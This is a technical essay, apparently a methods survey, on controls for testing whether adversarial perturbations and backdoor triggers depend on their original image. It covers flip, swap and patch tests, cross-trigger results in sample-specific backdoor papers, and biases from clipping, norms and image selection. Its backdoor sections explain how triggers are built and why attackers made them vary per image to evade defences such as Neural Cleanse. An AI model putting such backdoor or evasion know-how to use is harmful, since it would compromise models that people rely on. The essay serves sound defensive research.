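The effects were small but consistent, with a Cohen's d of about 0.2 in each experiment even when the perturbation limit was 2. At that limit, people in Experiment 4 chose the predicted version on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not been used to make the perturbations.

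Experiment 3 used a left-right flip because the two sides of a photograph tend to be more alike than the top and bottom. The flipped and unflipped perturbations were equal on every norm, but people still found images with the unflipped one more distorted, so equal size doesn't guarantee equal visibility, even on the same photograph. Veerabadran and colleagues ran a further control and concluded that this difference in perceived distortion didn't explain people's choices.

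Experiment 4 controls for distortion in another way, by showing people the same two versions of a photograph under two questions, such as "which looks more like a cat?" and "which looks more like a truck?" Their preference changed with the question, whereas a general dislike of distorted pictures would have led them to choose the same version both times. This design keeps the photograph and changes the target class. Swapping perturbations that share a target class between photographs does the reverse.

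A fifth experiment gives a clue about why alignment might matter. People compared perturbations from two kinds of network and strongly preferred (d = 0.91) those from self-attention networks, which compare distant parts of an image directly. These perturbations contained more edges and appeared to follow the edges in the photograph. If people respond to changes along existing edges, moving the perturbation to another photograph should weaken the effect. However, the preference rose only slightly with the difference in edge strength (a correlation of 0.16), so edge strength explains little of the variation in their choices.

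### Random noise as the comparison

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reported much larger effects in people, using perturbations from adversarially trained networks. Participants saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine kinds of animal. The perturbations had a Euclidean norm of at most 30, with pixel values from 0 to 1. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, that is a norm of up to 7,650, or a typical change of up to about 20 to each value.

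At this norm, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the perturbations targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing.

*Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* tested the effect of size alone by drawing random numbers from a normal distribution, scaling them to the chosen norm and clipping any pixel that left the valid range. According to its supplement, people's error rate was 13.4% with this noise and 11.6% on clean photographs, so noise of the same size explains almost none of the 90%.

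Two other comparisons help rule out simpler explanations. Perturbations from an ordinary network had little effect on people at the same norm, so optimising a pattern to fool a network is not enough. The researchers also blended in photographs of the target animal and reduced the change to the same norm, but people didn't choose that animal more often. Two photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a limit of 30 leaves the added animal at roughly 23% strength, probably too faint to recognise.

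None of these comparisons shows whether the successful perturbations depended on the photographs they were made for. Random noise has no edges or shapes, so outperforming it shows only that structure matters. When Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo started from images of pure noise instead of photographs, people chose the target animal about 70% of the time. The noise contained no animal, so the perturbation probably supplied most of the recognisable features. Such a perturbation might also work on another noise image, or even on a photograph, although Gaziv and colleagues later predicted that fixed perturbations would not control monkey neurons precisely.

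Researchers still use noise of equal size as a control in studies of brain models. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) compares this noise with perturbations that transfer from one model to another, and concludes that size alone cannot fully explain the transfer.

### What a flip cannot show

A flipped perturbation is added to the same image the original was made for. If the attack stops working, the perturbation needed either to line up with that image or to be the right way up. Flipping does not test whether the upright perturbation would work on another image.

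Suppose a perturbation contains a faint dog's face that makes a model classify almost any photograph as a dog. The model may not detect the face when it is upside down, so flipping the perturbation could make the attack fail on every photograph. A perturbation that only works on one image could give the same result. Adding the unflipped perturbation to other photographs would distinguish the two cases.

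| Perturbation | After a vertical flip | Upright on another image |
|---|---|---|
| a faint upright face that works on any image | probably fails | works |
| horizontal stripes that work on any image | probably works | works |
| changes that follow one image's edges | fails | probably fails |
| changes that follow a boat and its reflection in still water | may work | probably fails |

The boat is an exception because its photograph looks much the same upside down, so the flipped perturbation still lines up with the edges. So a flip can hide dependence on the image as well as wrongly suggest it.

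A short formula shows how a flip is related to a swap. Let F stand for flipping an image or a perturbation. Flipping twice restores the original, so

$$x + F\delta = F(Fx + \delta)$$

Adding a flipped perturbation to a photograph is the same as adding the original perturbation to a flipped photograph and then flipping the result. If left-right reversal has little effect on a model's output, a left-right flip is close to a swap in which the recipient is the mirror image of the donor. The recipient has the same label, colours and textures as the donor, but is aligned differently with the perturbation. This is a stricter test than a swap with an unrelated photograph, but it uses only one new recipient, so the result may not apply to others.

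This reasoning doesn't work as well for a vertical flip, because models and people are used to seeing most objects upright. Elsayed and colleagues' result therefore has two possible explanations. The perturbations may have fitted the edges of individual photographs, or they may have contained upright features of the target class that would have worked on many photographs.

Shifting the perturbation sideways would keep it upright but break its alignment with the image. Park and colleagues found that universal perturbations remain partly effective after such a shift. If a shifted perturbation lost its effect, it could still depend on what the picture shows, as the example of the shark facing the other way illustrated.

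### Swapping perturbations in a human study

Elsayed and colleagues' experiment could include a swap as a fifth condition, in which each cat photo would get a perturbation computed to make a different cat photo look like a dog. If people made as many mistakes as with the original perturbations, the effect would not depend on which photo the perturbation was made for. If accuracy returned to the level of the flip condition, that would be much better evidence of an image-specific effect than the flip alone.

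The donor has to come from the same class as the recipient. A dog image's perturbation is designed to push the classification towards "cat", so adding it to a cat image could make the cat easier to recognise. In the false condition, the donor should share the recipient's target class.

Clipping would not be a problem, because Elsayed and colleagues had already limited the pixel values of the clean photographs to between 40 and 215. Any of their perturbations can be added to any of these photographs without leaving the range of 0 to 255.

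The main practical constraint is participants' time. At a little over three seconds per trial, one person would need about nine hours to complete the full table for 100 photographs, and would see each photograph 100 times. It makes more sense to give each participant one shuffled set and vary the donors between participants.

Even one extra condition makes the existing comparisons less precise. In a 600-trial experiment, going from three conditions to four cuts the trials per condition from 200 to 150. At an error rate of 25%, this raises the standard error of the difference between two conditions for one person from about 4.3 percentage points to 5.0. That matters because the original effect was only 4 to 9 points, though more participants can make up for the lost precision.

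Swapping perturbations between images keeps the norm the same but may make a perturbation much easier to see. For example, a cat's fur can hide fine stripes that would stand out against a clear sky. Elsayed and colleagues also noticed that small changes can look larger in dark parts of a picture.

A change in the pattern's visibility could affect the result in either direction. A more visible pattern might distract people and cause more mistakes, which would make the attack seem less dependent on its image than it is. Greater visibility might also make any features of the target class in the pattern easier to recognise. On a busy background, people might make fewer mistakes simply because they couldn't see those features.

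The experimenter should therefore measure how visible the perturbation is on the recipient image as well as on the donor. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) describes a suitable method. Fifty people tried to detect perturbations in pairs of images, including pairs in which both images were clean or both were perturbed. These extra pairs allow a correction for people's tendency to report a perturbation whether or not they see one. With a size limit of 1, people were right 51% of the time, almost exactly chance.

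*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) uses a simpler task, in which 330 people judged single images that were either clean or had one of four sizes of perturbation. Neither design includes swapped perturbations, but both could. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) applies ten perturbation patterns to each of three photographs, a panda, a macaw and a cat. A similar layout could show how much a perturbation's visibility depends on the photograph it is added to.

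If visibility differs, the experimenter could choose donors and recipients with similar brightness and texture, or weaken the more visible perturbations. With weakening, the matched and swapped perturbations would no longer have the same norm. Reporting both versions would show whether the conclusion depends on this choice.

Testing the swap on a network first could help choose the photographs, but it can't replace the human experiment. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which adversarially trained networks disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two networks' answers. On pictures designed to make a given network disagree with another, that network's answer predicted a person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority view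 of other people predicted it at least 85% of the time. The gap would be smaller on ordinary photographs, which aren't designed to expose disagreements, but a network could still give a different answer from people on a swap.

### Rearranged noise and replaced patches in machine tests

Experimenters can easily combine several controls when testing machines. In a patch rearrangement, the experimenter cuts the perturbation into squares, moves them around and adds the result to the intact photograph. If the attack still works, it does not need the perturbation's original layout. If it fails, the new edges between squares could be part of the reason.

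*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) controls for the edges created between patches when whole photographs are rearranged. The researchers copied the two-pixel-wide borders between the rearranged patches and laid them over the original photograph, which added a similar grid without moving the rest of the picture. They concluded that the networks performed worse mainly because the spatial structure was lost, not because of the grid. The same method would work for a rearranged perturbation.

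A different test is to cut the photograph and its perturbation into squares and rearrange them together. The two stay aligned inside each square, so an attack that works through small local details may survive. Perturbations from repeated gradient steps can keep some of their effect when the squares are large, whereas noisier perturbations from an evolutionary search tend to lose it. Because the rearrangement also breaks up the object, the right baseline is the clean photograph rearranged in the same order.

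Replacing the contents of a patch tests whether the attack works because of the patch's design or merely because a patch is there. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe such a test on traffic-sign classifiers in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. They optimised square patches to make a model give a consistent wrong answer, then replaced the contents with random noise, solid black or a traffic sign that was not among the model's labels.

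They put the patches either in the top right corner of the picture or on the sign itself, and used three sizes for each position.

| Content | In the corner | On the sign |
|---|---|---|
| optimised pattern | most effective at every size | most effective at every size |
| unrelated sign | some effect, but much less than the optimised pattern | almost always below 10% success at the smallest size |
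| random noise | no effect at any size | almost always below 10% success at the smallest size |
| solid black | no effect at any size | better than noise or the unrelated sign, with some successes even at the smallest size |

The clearest results come from the corner, where black and noise patches failed even at 48 pixels wide in a 256-pixel image, so the presence of a patch was not enough. On the sign, a patch also hides part of the object, which probably explains why plain black worked better there. Some of the optimised patch's success on the sign may also come from covering useful details.

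"Equal size" here means equal area. The norms can still differ, because a black patch changes a white sign much more than a dark one. The test also doesn't show whether a patch depends on a particular photograph, because Reese and colleagues optimised each patch to work consistently across images. Placing the same patch on new photographs of the same type of sign would test whether it works beyond the images used to make it.

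## Backdoor triggers tested on the wrong image

A model with a backdoor works normally unless an image carries the trigger. The trigger can be a yellow sticker on a stop sign or a faint pattern spread over the whole image.

The earliest triggers were the same on every image, so a defender could search for them. Neural Cleanse, for example, finds the smallest pattern that turns clean images into each label and raises an alarm if one label's pattern is unusually small. According to Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, the success of such defences led attackers to prefer triggers that vary from image to image. But this variety does not protect the attacker if each trigger also works on other images. Some researchers therefore claim that each of their triggers works only on its own image, a property called trigger exclusivity, and test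 this by putting triggers on the wrong images.

### Pairing that the training enforces

Nguyen and Tran use a network that generates a different trigger for each image. In their cross-trigger test, they apply the trigger generated for one image to a different test image and count how often the model still gives the correct label. The models were correct on 95.25% of handwritten digits (MNIST), 88.16% of small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and 96.80% of German traffic signs (GTSRB). When each image had its own trigger, the models gave the attacker's label at least 99.3% of the time.

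The test counts correct answers, so the error rate is only an upper limit on how often the wrong trigger worked. The CIFAR-10 model misclassified 11.84% of the images with mismatched triggers, but it also misclassified 5.35% of clean images.

Nguyen and Tran had trained the models to pass this test. About a tenth of the training images carried their own triggers and the attacker's label. Another tenth carried triggers made for other images but kept their correct labels, which taught the models to ignore a trigger on the wrong image.

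A CIFAR-10 model trained without those mismatched examples performed as well as before on clean images and on images with their own triggers, but its accuracy with mismatched triggers was about 10%. A model that labeled every picture an airplane, the attacker's label, would also score 10%, because one CIFAR-10 picture in ten is an airplane. So nearly every trigger probably worked on nearly every image. Neural Cleanse also detected this model easily, giving it a score of 9.43, when anything above 2 counts as suspicious.

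Nguyen and Tran found that training on a few mismatched examples was enough to change this. Accuracy with mismatched triggers was about 80% when these examples made up 2.5% of the training images, and 93% when they made up 50%.

These models were therefore trained to depend on the pairing between trigger and image. They show that a network can learn to check whether a trigger belongs to an image, but not that triggers made for individual images tend to be image-specific. The triggers here became image-specific only through this training. Any pairing effect in an ordinary adversarial attack on a model without a backdoor would arise without such training, so Nguyen and Tran's high accuracies are a poor guide to what a shuffled batch of adversarial perturbations would do.

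The trained models had learned more than a list of matching pairs, since the test images and their triggers were new to them. It is less clear how they match a trigger to its image. Nguyen and Tran found that smoothing the CIFAR-10 images after adding the triggers left the attack success rate above 99%, which suggests that the match does not rely on the finest details. However, when Hou and colleagues tested the same kind of attack, JPEG compression cut its success rate to below 2%, while flipping the images together with their triggers left it at 74%. The smoothing result may also be misleading, because smoothing lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.65% to 69.30%, and some of the smoothed images might have received the attacker's label even without a trigger.

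The cross-trigger test also differs slightly from a swap of added perturbations. Nguyen and Tran's triggers partly replace the pixels underneath:

$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1 - m) + p \odot m$$

where p is the pattern, m is a mask that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Moving p and m to another image changes the size of the perturbation, because a white pattern alters a dark picture more than a light one.

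### Pairing that the swap reveals

In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li and colleagues use faint noise patterns as triggers, which hide the same short piece of text in every image. To test whether a trigger works only on the image it was made for, they added the noise made for one randomly chosen test image to another. They had not trained their models on mismatched triggers, so any dependence on the original image was not explicitly trained in.

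On photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, the attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 23.3% when triggers were tested on the wrong images. On faces of 100 people from MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs, it fell only from 100% to 98.1%. Models without a backdoor gave the attacker's label 0.0% and 0.1% of the time, so the background rate is negligible. By this test, most of the attack's effect on ImageNet depends on pairing each trigger with its own image, but almost none of its effect on faces does.

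Li and colleagues suggest that the face triggers carry over to other faces because most facial features are similar. This is plausible because they had aligned and cropped the faces, so the eyes and mouth of the donor and the recipient were in roughly the same places. If a trigger's noise follows the edges in its image, it would still fit fairly well after the swap. Two ImageNet photographs, such as one of a teapot and one of a beach, have much less in common.

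But their other results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. The face model also gave the attacker's label for 99.9% of everyday photographs and 99.9% of images made of pure random noise, when each carried a trigger made for it. The model can therefore detect a trigger on images that look nothing like faces. It may have learned to respond to something all the triggers share, perhaps a trace of the hidden text, while the ImageNet model learned to respond to a combination of trigger and image. In that case, the difference between the datasets would come from what each model learned in training, not from the similarity of the test images.

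Li and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations by swapping triggers among everyday photographs and testing them on the face model. A success rate near 98% would mean that the model accepts mismatched triggers in general, while a rate near 23% would favour their explanation. Testing swapped face triggers on the ImageNet model would provide a second check. Training several models on each dataset would also help, because models trained on the same images might differ in how much they depend on the pairing of trigger and image.

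### What a low success rate should be compared with

Hou and colleagues attacked four labels at once, which makes the shuffled results harder to interpret. Their method hides a picture from the target class inside another image. They took the residual of image i + 1, the difference between its altered and clean versions, and added it to image i. The attack's success rate fell from at least 96% to between 7.84% and 25.01% on the first three datasets. It fell to 26.20% on ten classes from ImageNet. They conclude that the residuals are "sample-specific and unique".

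A model that ignored the residual and labelled every image correctly would still give the attack a success rate of about 10% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset, if the test includes images from the target classes. With ten equally common classes, one recipient in ten would already belong to the class the residual was aiming for, so its correct label would count as a success. The test does seem to include such images, because a stripped-down version of the attack, which Hou and colleagues call ineffective, still scored 11.08% on CIFAR-10. Against the 10% baseline, the shuffled rates of about 15% on CIFAR-10 show only a small effect. Traffic signs have 43 classes, so the baseline there is probably only a few percent.

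A different baseline applies if the residual still affects the model's output but no longer determines which target the model produces. If the model produced one of the four targets at random, the success rate would be 25%. It would also be 25% if the model always produced the same target and the four were used equally often. Hou and colleagues report seven shuffled rates, of which three are between 24% and 27% and a fourth is 23.48%.

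The two readings imply very different error rates. A model that always chose one of the four targets at random would misclassify about 90% of the images in a set with ten equally common classes. The mismatched residuals would then still cause many errors, and only the choice of label would depend on the pairing. Rates close to 25% don't prove that this happened, since a model that was unaffected by most residuals and gave the target label for a few could produce the same rate. Counting how often the model gave each label, and how often it was still correct, would show which reading is right.

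A faint trigger may also fail on a new image because the background is busier, even if the trigger doesn't depend on its original image. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026), which studies backdoors in vision-language models, reports that noise with a maximum change of 8 out of 255 fails because the image background easily disrupts it. The paper's other triggers have high success rates even when both the image and the trigger are new to the model.

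Another problem arises when the trigger targets a particular object in the image. *IAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attacks models that locate objects from a description. Its triggers depend on both the image and the object the attacker wants the model to find. A trigger meant to direct the model to a "Play Now" button can't succeed on a recipient image with no such button, so a fair swap would use only recipients that contain the donor's target object.

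### The same operation can change every image differently

Suppose the trigger is a slight blur. The attacker can apply the same blur filter to every image, but the pixel changes follow each image's edges. If an experimenter records the changes the filter makes to a photo of a cat and adds them to a photo of a truck, the truck stays sharp and gets a faint outline of the cat. The trigger would then seem to depend heavily on the image it was made for, even though the same filter works on every image.

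Real attacks work in a similar way. *DeBackdoor* (2025) describes WaNet, an attack that warps each image slightly. It classifies WaNet's trigger as sample-specific because the warping changes every image differently. Applying one image's pixel changes to another would test whether those changes still work there, but not whether the attacker needs a new trigger for each image.

The lowest shuffled success rates in this group of studies may have such an explanation. In *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder*, the attacker adds visible marks to an image and then passes it through a denoising autoencoder, a network that rebuilds the whole image without the marks. The marks were random noise blended into the image, coloured corners or coloured edges. With their own triggers, at least 99.8% of images received the attacker's label. With a trigger from a randomly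 selected image, the rate was at most 0.24% on ImageNet and 1.52% on faces.

Rebuilding an ImageNet picture with the autoencoder changes its pixel values by about 16 out of 255 (root mean square). The backdoored model might respond to faint traces of the marks, or to the texture that the autoencoder gives every image it rebuilds. In the second case, the trigger would work on any image passed through the autoencoder, even though the residual from one image is useless on others. Three very different marks gave similar results, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. Passing unmarked images through the autoencoder would test it directly, because the model should also give them the attacker's label if the rebuilding is the trigger.

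For this kind of attack, swapping the operation's settings between images would be more informative than swapping the pixel changes. If every image uses the same settings, there is nothing to swap, and the trigger is not specific to any image.

### How far a result carries to another dataset

The four studies measured the effect of mismatched triggers in different ways, so their rates aren't fully comparable. For Nguyen and Tran, the last column gives all errors, including those the model would have made anyway. Where a cell for Hou and colleagues has two figures, the first is for one hidden picture per target and the second is for ten.

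| Study | Donor | Dataset | Success with own trigger | Success with another image's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Tran | random other image | MNIST | 99.5% | at most 4.8% |
| Nguyen and Tran | random other image | CIFAR-10 | 99.3% | at most 11.8% |
| Nguyen and Tran | random other image | GTSRB | 99.8% | at most 3.2% |
| Li and colleagues | random other test image | ImageNet, 200 classes | 99.5% | 23.3% |
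| Li and colleagues | random other test image | MS-Celeb-1M, 100 people | 100% | 98.1% |
| Hou and colleagues | next image in the test set | MNIST | 99.9%, 96.2% | 24.5%, 25.0% |
| Hou and colleagues | next image in the test set | CIFAR-10 | 99.7%, 98.2% | 15.3%, 15.0% |
| Hou and colleagues | next image in the test set | GTSRB | 98.9%, 99.1% | 23.5%, 7.8% |
| Hou and colleagues | next image in the test set | ImageNet, 10 classes (two pictures per target) | 96.8% | 26.2% |
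| *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor* | random other image | ImageNet, 200 classes | 99.8% to 99.9% | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor* | random other image | MS-Celeb-1M, 155 people | 99.9% to 100% | 0.5% to 1.5% |

The success rate with an image's own trigger is above 96% in every row, so it doesn't predict the success rate after a swap. Testing on one dataset isn't reliable either. Li and colleagues' method would have seemed to produce mostly image-specific triggers if they had tested only ImageNet, and almost universal ones if they had tested only faces.

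Li and colleagues and the autoencoder paper both tested faces from MS-Celeb-1M, but their shuffled rates were 98.1% and at most 1.5%, respectively. Similarity between faces is therefore not enough by itself to make triggers interchangeable. This comparison is rough, because the two papers used different selections of people, image sizes and networks. All three versions of the autoencoder attack did have higher shuffled rates on faces than on ImageNet, as the similarity explanation would predict, but only by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points.

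When Hou and colleagues used ten hidden pictures per target instead of one, the shuffled rate for traffic signs dropped from 23.5% to 7.8%, while the rates for digits and small photographs barely changed. One possible explanation is that the first traffic-sign model still assigned most mismatched images to some target and the second did not. Another is that the two training runs differed by chance.

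Nguyen and Tran's results are more consistent across datasets, as expected, because they trained for the same behaviour on each one. They also tried an attack in which each image's target was the next label in the list, and accuracy with mismatched triggers was again between 89% and 95%. An attacker who applies the same training to a new dataset can reasonably expect a similar result. Dependence that was discovered rather than trained for may not carry over to a new dataset, so it needs to be tested on each one.

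### Other triggers for the same backdoor

*BELT* (2023) uses "exclusivity" in a second sense, to mean how little a trigger can change before it stops working. A sticker that must be an exact shade of yellow to work would be highly exclusive in this sense, even if it worked on every image.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, tested whether an image can have more than one working trigger, using models with several kinds of backdoor, including Nguyen and Tran's. They measured how the original triggers shift the model's internal features on average, then searched, image by image, for new perturbations that produced the attacker's label and shifted the features in the same direction. With a maximum change of 32 out of 255, the search succeeded on 63% to 98% of images for Nguyen and Tran's backdoor, depending on the dataset and network. They argue that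 "uniqueness in pixel space does not imply uniqueness in feature space".

This is consistent with the cross-trigger test, because many different patterns can activate the backdoor on one image even if none of them works on another. Abad and colleagues computed each alternative pattern for a specific image and left finding a single pattern that works on many images to future work.

It is also unclear how many of the alternatives use the backdoor at all, since a targeted attack of this size can often succeed on a model without one. Guiding the search along the backdoor direction did not help with Nguyen and Tran's backdoor. On CIFAR-10, for example, the guided search succeeded on 92.36% of images, compared with 93.63% for an ordinary targeted attack. Abad and colleagues checked that moving an image's features along the measured direction produces the attacker's label, but they used a backdoor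 triggered by a fixed patch, where a shared direction is less surprising.

At a smaller limit of 8 out of 255, the ordinary attack reached the attacker's label on 22% of CIFAR-10 images for Nguyen and Tran's backdoor, compared with 97% to 99% for the other three. Training a model to ignore mismatched triggers may also make it harder for other small perturbations to push the model towards that label.

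To test the idea of a shared direction more directly, an experimenter could record how a trigger shifts the model's features for its own image, then add that shift to the features of a different image. If the model gave the attacker's label, the feature shifts would be interchangeable between images, even though each trigger's pixel pattern works only on its own image.

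## The inference from a shuffled batch, premise by premise

Suppose a model's error rate falls from 95% to 30% when the perturbations move to other images. It takes an argument in five steps to get from this drop to a claim about image content:

1. The matched and shuffled batches contain the same images and the same perturbations.
2. They differ only in which image carries which perturbation.
3. The model makes more errors on the matched batch.
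4. So the attack depends on the pairing.
5. So the attack depends on image content.

Steps 1 to 3 describe the experiment, and each can be false without anyone noticing. Steps 4 and 5 are inferences, which can fail even if the experiment is sound.

### Whether the perturbations stay the same

Both batches use the same saved perturbations, but clipping can change what the images receive. Suppose a perturbation raises a pixel value by 32, and the recipient image already has a value of 250 there. Clipping caps the value at 255, so it rises by only 5, less than a sixth of the intended change.

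The matched batch usually avoids this loss, because attacks such as *SPIN* have already clipped each perturbation to suit its own image.

The size of the loss depends on the images. Suppose a tenth of the values in every image are at the maximum, in random places, and the attack tries to raise half of all values and lower the rest. The saved perturbation lacks 5% of the intended changes, and adding it to a recipient image loses nearly 5% more. In a roughly linear model, the shuffled perturbations would lower the margins by about 5% less than they would without this second loss. That is far too little to explain a drop from 95% to 30%, but it could account for a pairing effect of one or two percentage points.

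In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) added random noise to images and found that clipping had little effect on the noise's statistics. But they based the noise on their adversarial perturbations, which for ImageNet photographs had a standard deviation of about 2 out of 255. Noise this faint rarely pushes pixels past the limits of their range, so the finding may not apply to a perturbation of 32.

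Handwritten digits are a harder case, because most of the image is a black background that can't get any darker. Tabacof and Valle noticed a faint "erasing-and-rewriting" effect in their perturbations for digits. If a perturbation darkens a stroke of the digit it was made for, much of that darkening will fall on black background in another image, where clipping removes it. The attack may then fail because there is no stroke to erase, which would be a real dependence on the image, or only because clipping weakened the perturbation.

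Measuring the average norm of each batch after clipping shows how serious the problem is. To avoid it, the experimenter can compress the pixel range before running the attack, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* did by leaving a gap of 40 at each end. The digit's background can then get darker, so a drop in errors can't come from clipping. That gap also reduces the contrast by almost a third, so the clean batch needs the same compression.

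### Perturbations only just large enough for their donor

Even without clipping, a perturbation's size may suit its donor better than its recipient, because many attacks search for the smallest change that works. Tabacof and Valle's attack, for example, uses a constant to balance the perturbation's size against its success, and repeatedly narrows the constant's range until it finds roughly the smallest perturbation that still produces the chosen label.

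Suppose a model has the same weak direction for three photographs of cats. The smallest perturbations along this direction that fool the model have sizes 1, 2 and 6 for the three photographs, and the attack finds exactly these perturbations. The bold cells are the matched pairs.

| Perturbation | Cat that needs 1 | Cat that needs 2 | Cat that needs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| size 1 | **error** | correct | correct |
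| size 2 | error | **error** | correct |
| size 6 | error | error | **error** |

Exactly three of the six mismatched pairs succeed, so the error rate falls from 100% to 50% even though all the perturbations point in the same direction. For any two images that require perturbations of different sizes, the larger perturbation works on both images and the smaller one works only on its own. Half of the mismatched pairs therefore fail, whatever the particular sizes and however large the batch is.

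Comparing average margins gives the right answer here. If each unit of size lowers the margin by one point, the average drop is 3 for both matched and mismatched pairs, because both groups use each perturbation equally often. So if the groups' error rates differ greatly but their average margin changes do not, there is reason to suspect that the perturbations differ in size.

Real perturbations can vary in size about as much as these do. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained a separate network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. For each image, they tried perturbations of 256 sizes along the gradient at the clean image and took the smallest that worked. On test images of aeroplanes and ships, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the Euclidean norms of these perturbations had a mean of 0.83 and a standard deviation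 of 0.83.

Sutton and colleagues also proved a theorem about when a perturbation works on other images of the same class. In their simplest model, the images of each class lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and the boundary between the two classes is flat. Every image in a class therefore has the same best attack direction. If a perturbation pushes its donor past the boundary by more than a distance γ, it also fools another random image of that class with a probability of at least

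$$\left(1 - A\left(1 - \frac{\gamma^2}{4}\right)^{n/2}\right)^2$$

where A is 1 if the images fill the ball evenly and larger if they are more concentrated. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values. With n = 3,072 and A = 1, the guarantee is 96% for γ = 0.1 and 38% for γ = 0.05, and it disappears as γ approaches zero. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing for an attack that stops as soon as the label changes, even though the direction is the same for the whole class.

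In this model, a small extra push is enough because most images lie at nearly the same distance from the boundary when n is large. The perturbations that Sutton and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 varied much more in size, so a small extra push probably wouldn't be enough there.

Rescaling all the perturbations to a common norm before the swap fixes this. At a norm of 2, the model misclassifies two of the three cats whichever perturbation is added to each, so the matched and shuffled rates are equal. At a norm of 6, it misclassifies all three in both batches. A difference in norm can't explain any gap that remains after rescaling.

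### The same bias in animal experiments

Psychologists have debated a similar problem since the 1960s. In a yoked control design, two animals receive the same events, but only one can influence them. For example, one animal can end an electric shock by jumping onto a perch, and its yoked partner gets a shock of the same length whatever it does. If the two later behave differently, the difference seems to come from having control, because their shocks were identical.

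Russell Church argued in 1964 that this conclusion doesn't follow, because random differences between animals can produce a systematic bias. Job (1987), in *Learned helplessness in chickens*, explains how. Suppose that animals sensitive to shock escape faster, and that long shocks do lasting harm only to sensitive animals. A sensitive animal with control keeps its own shocks short, but one yoked to an insensitive partner gets long shocks. Only yoked animals can therefore suffer lasting harm. If half of the animals are sensitive, this happens in a quarter of the pairs. If sensitivity varies continuously, and the bias affects every yoked animal that is more sensitive than its partner, half of the yoked animals are affected.

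Half of the mismatched pairs in the cat example failed for much the same reason. An animal that controls its shocks gets ones that suit its own sensitivity, just as each cat image got a perturbation of the size it needed, but the yoked partner gets shocks that suit a different animal. Random mismatches between cat images don't cancel out, because a perturbation that is too small turns a success into a failure, while one that is too large can't improve on a success.

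It is an open question how often this bias explains real results. Cormier (1974), in *Bias in Avoidance-Yoked Eyelid Conditioning Comparisons*, ran three experiments with a total of 228 rabbits. Some rabbits could avoid a shock by blinking, while their yoked partners could not. Cormier tried several ways of correcting for mismatches, including matching the rabbits before pairing them and yoking several partners to one animal. Cormier concluded that the differences in learning came from the bias and not from having control.

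Job reached a different conclusion with newly hatched chickens. Each chick that could end its shocks had two yoked partners. A day later, in a new escape task, the yoked chicks failed on 53% of trials, compared with 21% for the chicks that had had control and 3% for chicks that had received no shocks. The bias should have affected about half of the 18 yoked chicks, but 16 showed the effect, which the bias alone can't easily explain. The scores of chicks yoked to the same partner also weren't correlated, although they had received identical shocks. This is weak evidence, because there were only nine such pairs.

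Job's method of giving two animals the same shocks also works for perturbations. If an experimenter adds one perturbation to several images and it fails on nearly all of them, it may simply be too small. The bias is much easier to remove from a shuffled control than from an animal experiment, because shocks change an animal and a chick can't go through every condition from a fresh start. A network in evaluation mode doesn't change when it classifies an image, so the experimenter can test every perturbation, at any size, on every image.

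Church described a second source of bias. An animal's sensitivity can vary from moment to moment, and an animal with control can end a shock sooner when it is more sensitive. A fixed classifier has no equivalent variation, because it always gives the same output for the same image, but an image generator that uses random numbers can respond differently each time.

### Other differences between the batches

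A shuffled control should therefore test perturbations with seeds that were not used to optimise them, and give each photograph the same seed in every batch. *SPIN* reuses the same random noise while it optimises a perturbation, so the perturbation could come to depend on that noise as well as on the photograph. It then tests the result with new seeds.

The text instruction can cause a similar problem in image editing. *SPIN* optimises each perturbation for one instruction and measures how often the edit fails or is badly degraded. On Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator, this rate was 90% with the original instruction and 85% with new ones. For SIFM, a competing method, it fell from 82% to 69%. Every photograph kept its own perturbation in these tests. If an experimenter swaps perturbations between photographs with different instructions, the change of instruction could therefore cause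 part of the drop. Testing both batches with new instructions avoids this.

For classifiers, the main risk is leaving batch normalisation in training mode, where the other images in a batch affect each image's score. If the attack also ran in this mode, it fitted each perturbation to a particular group of images. A perturbation from a donor in another batch may then fail because the group has changed, even if the donor's own content doesn't matter. Training mode can also hide a universal pattern, because the network subtracts the batch average, which removes part of any shift that all the images share.

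A quick check is to run an image alone and then in a batch. In evaluation mode, the logits should match apart from rounding. This check won't detect every layer that should be active only during training. For instance, some of Sutton and colleagues' networks had a layer that added random noise to each training image. If such a layer stayed on, the logits would change even when the same image ran twice on its own.

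### Which images the experimenter keeps

Fixed points and saturated error rates tend to hide a pairing effect, but selecting images by whether the attack worked can make one appear where none exists. Suppose the pairing makes no difference, and any perturbation has a 60% chance of fooling the model on any image. Both batches then have an error rate of about 60%. If the experimenter keeps only the images on which the matched attack succeeded, this selection alone raises the matched rate to 100% and leaves the shuffled rate at about 60%, a gap of 40 points.

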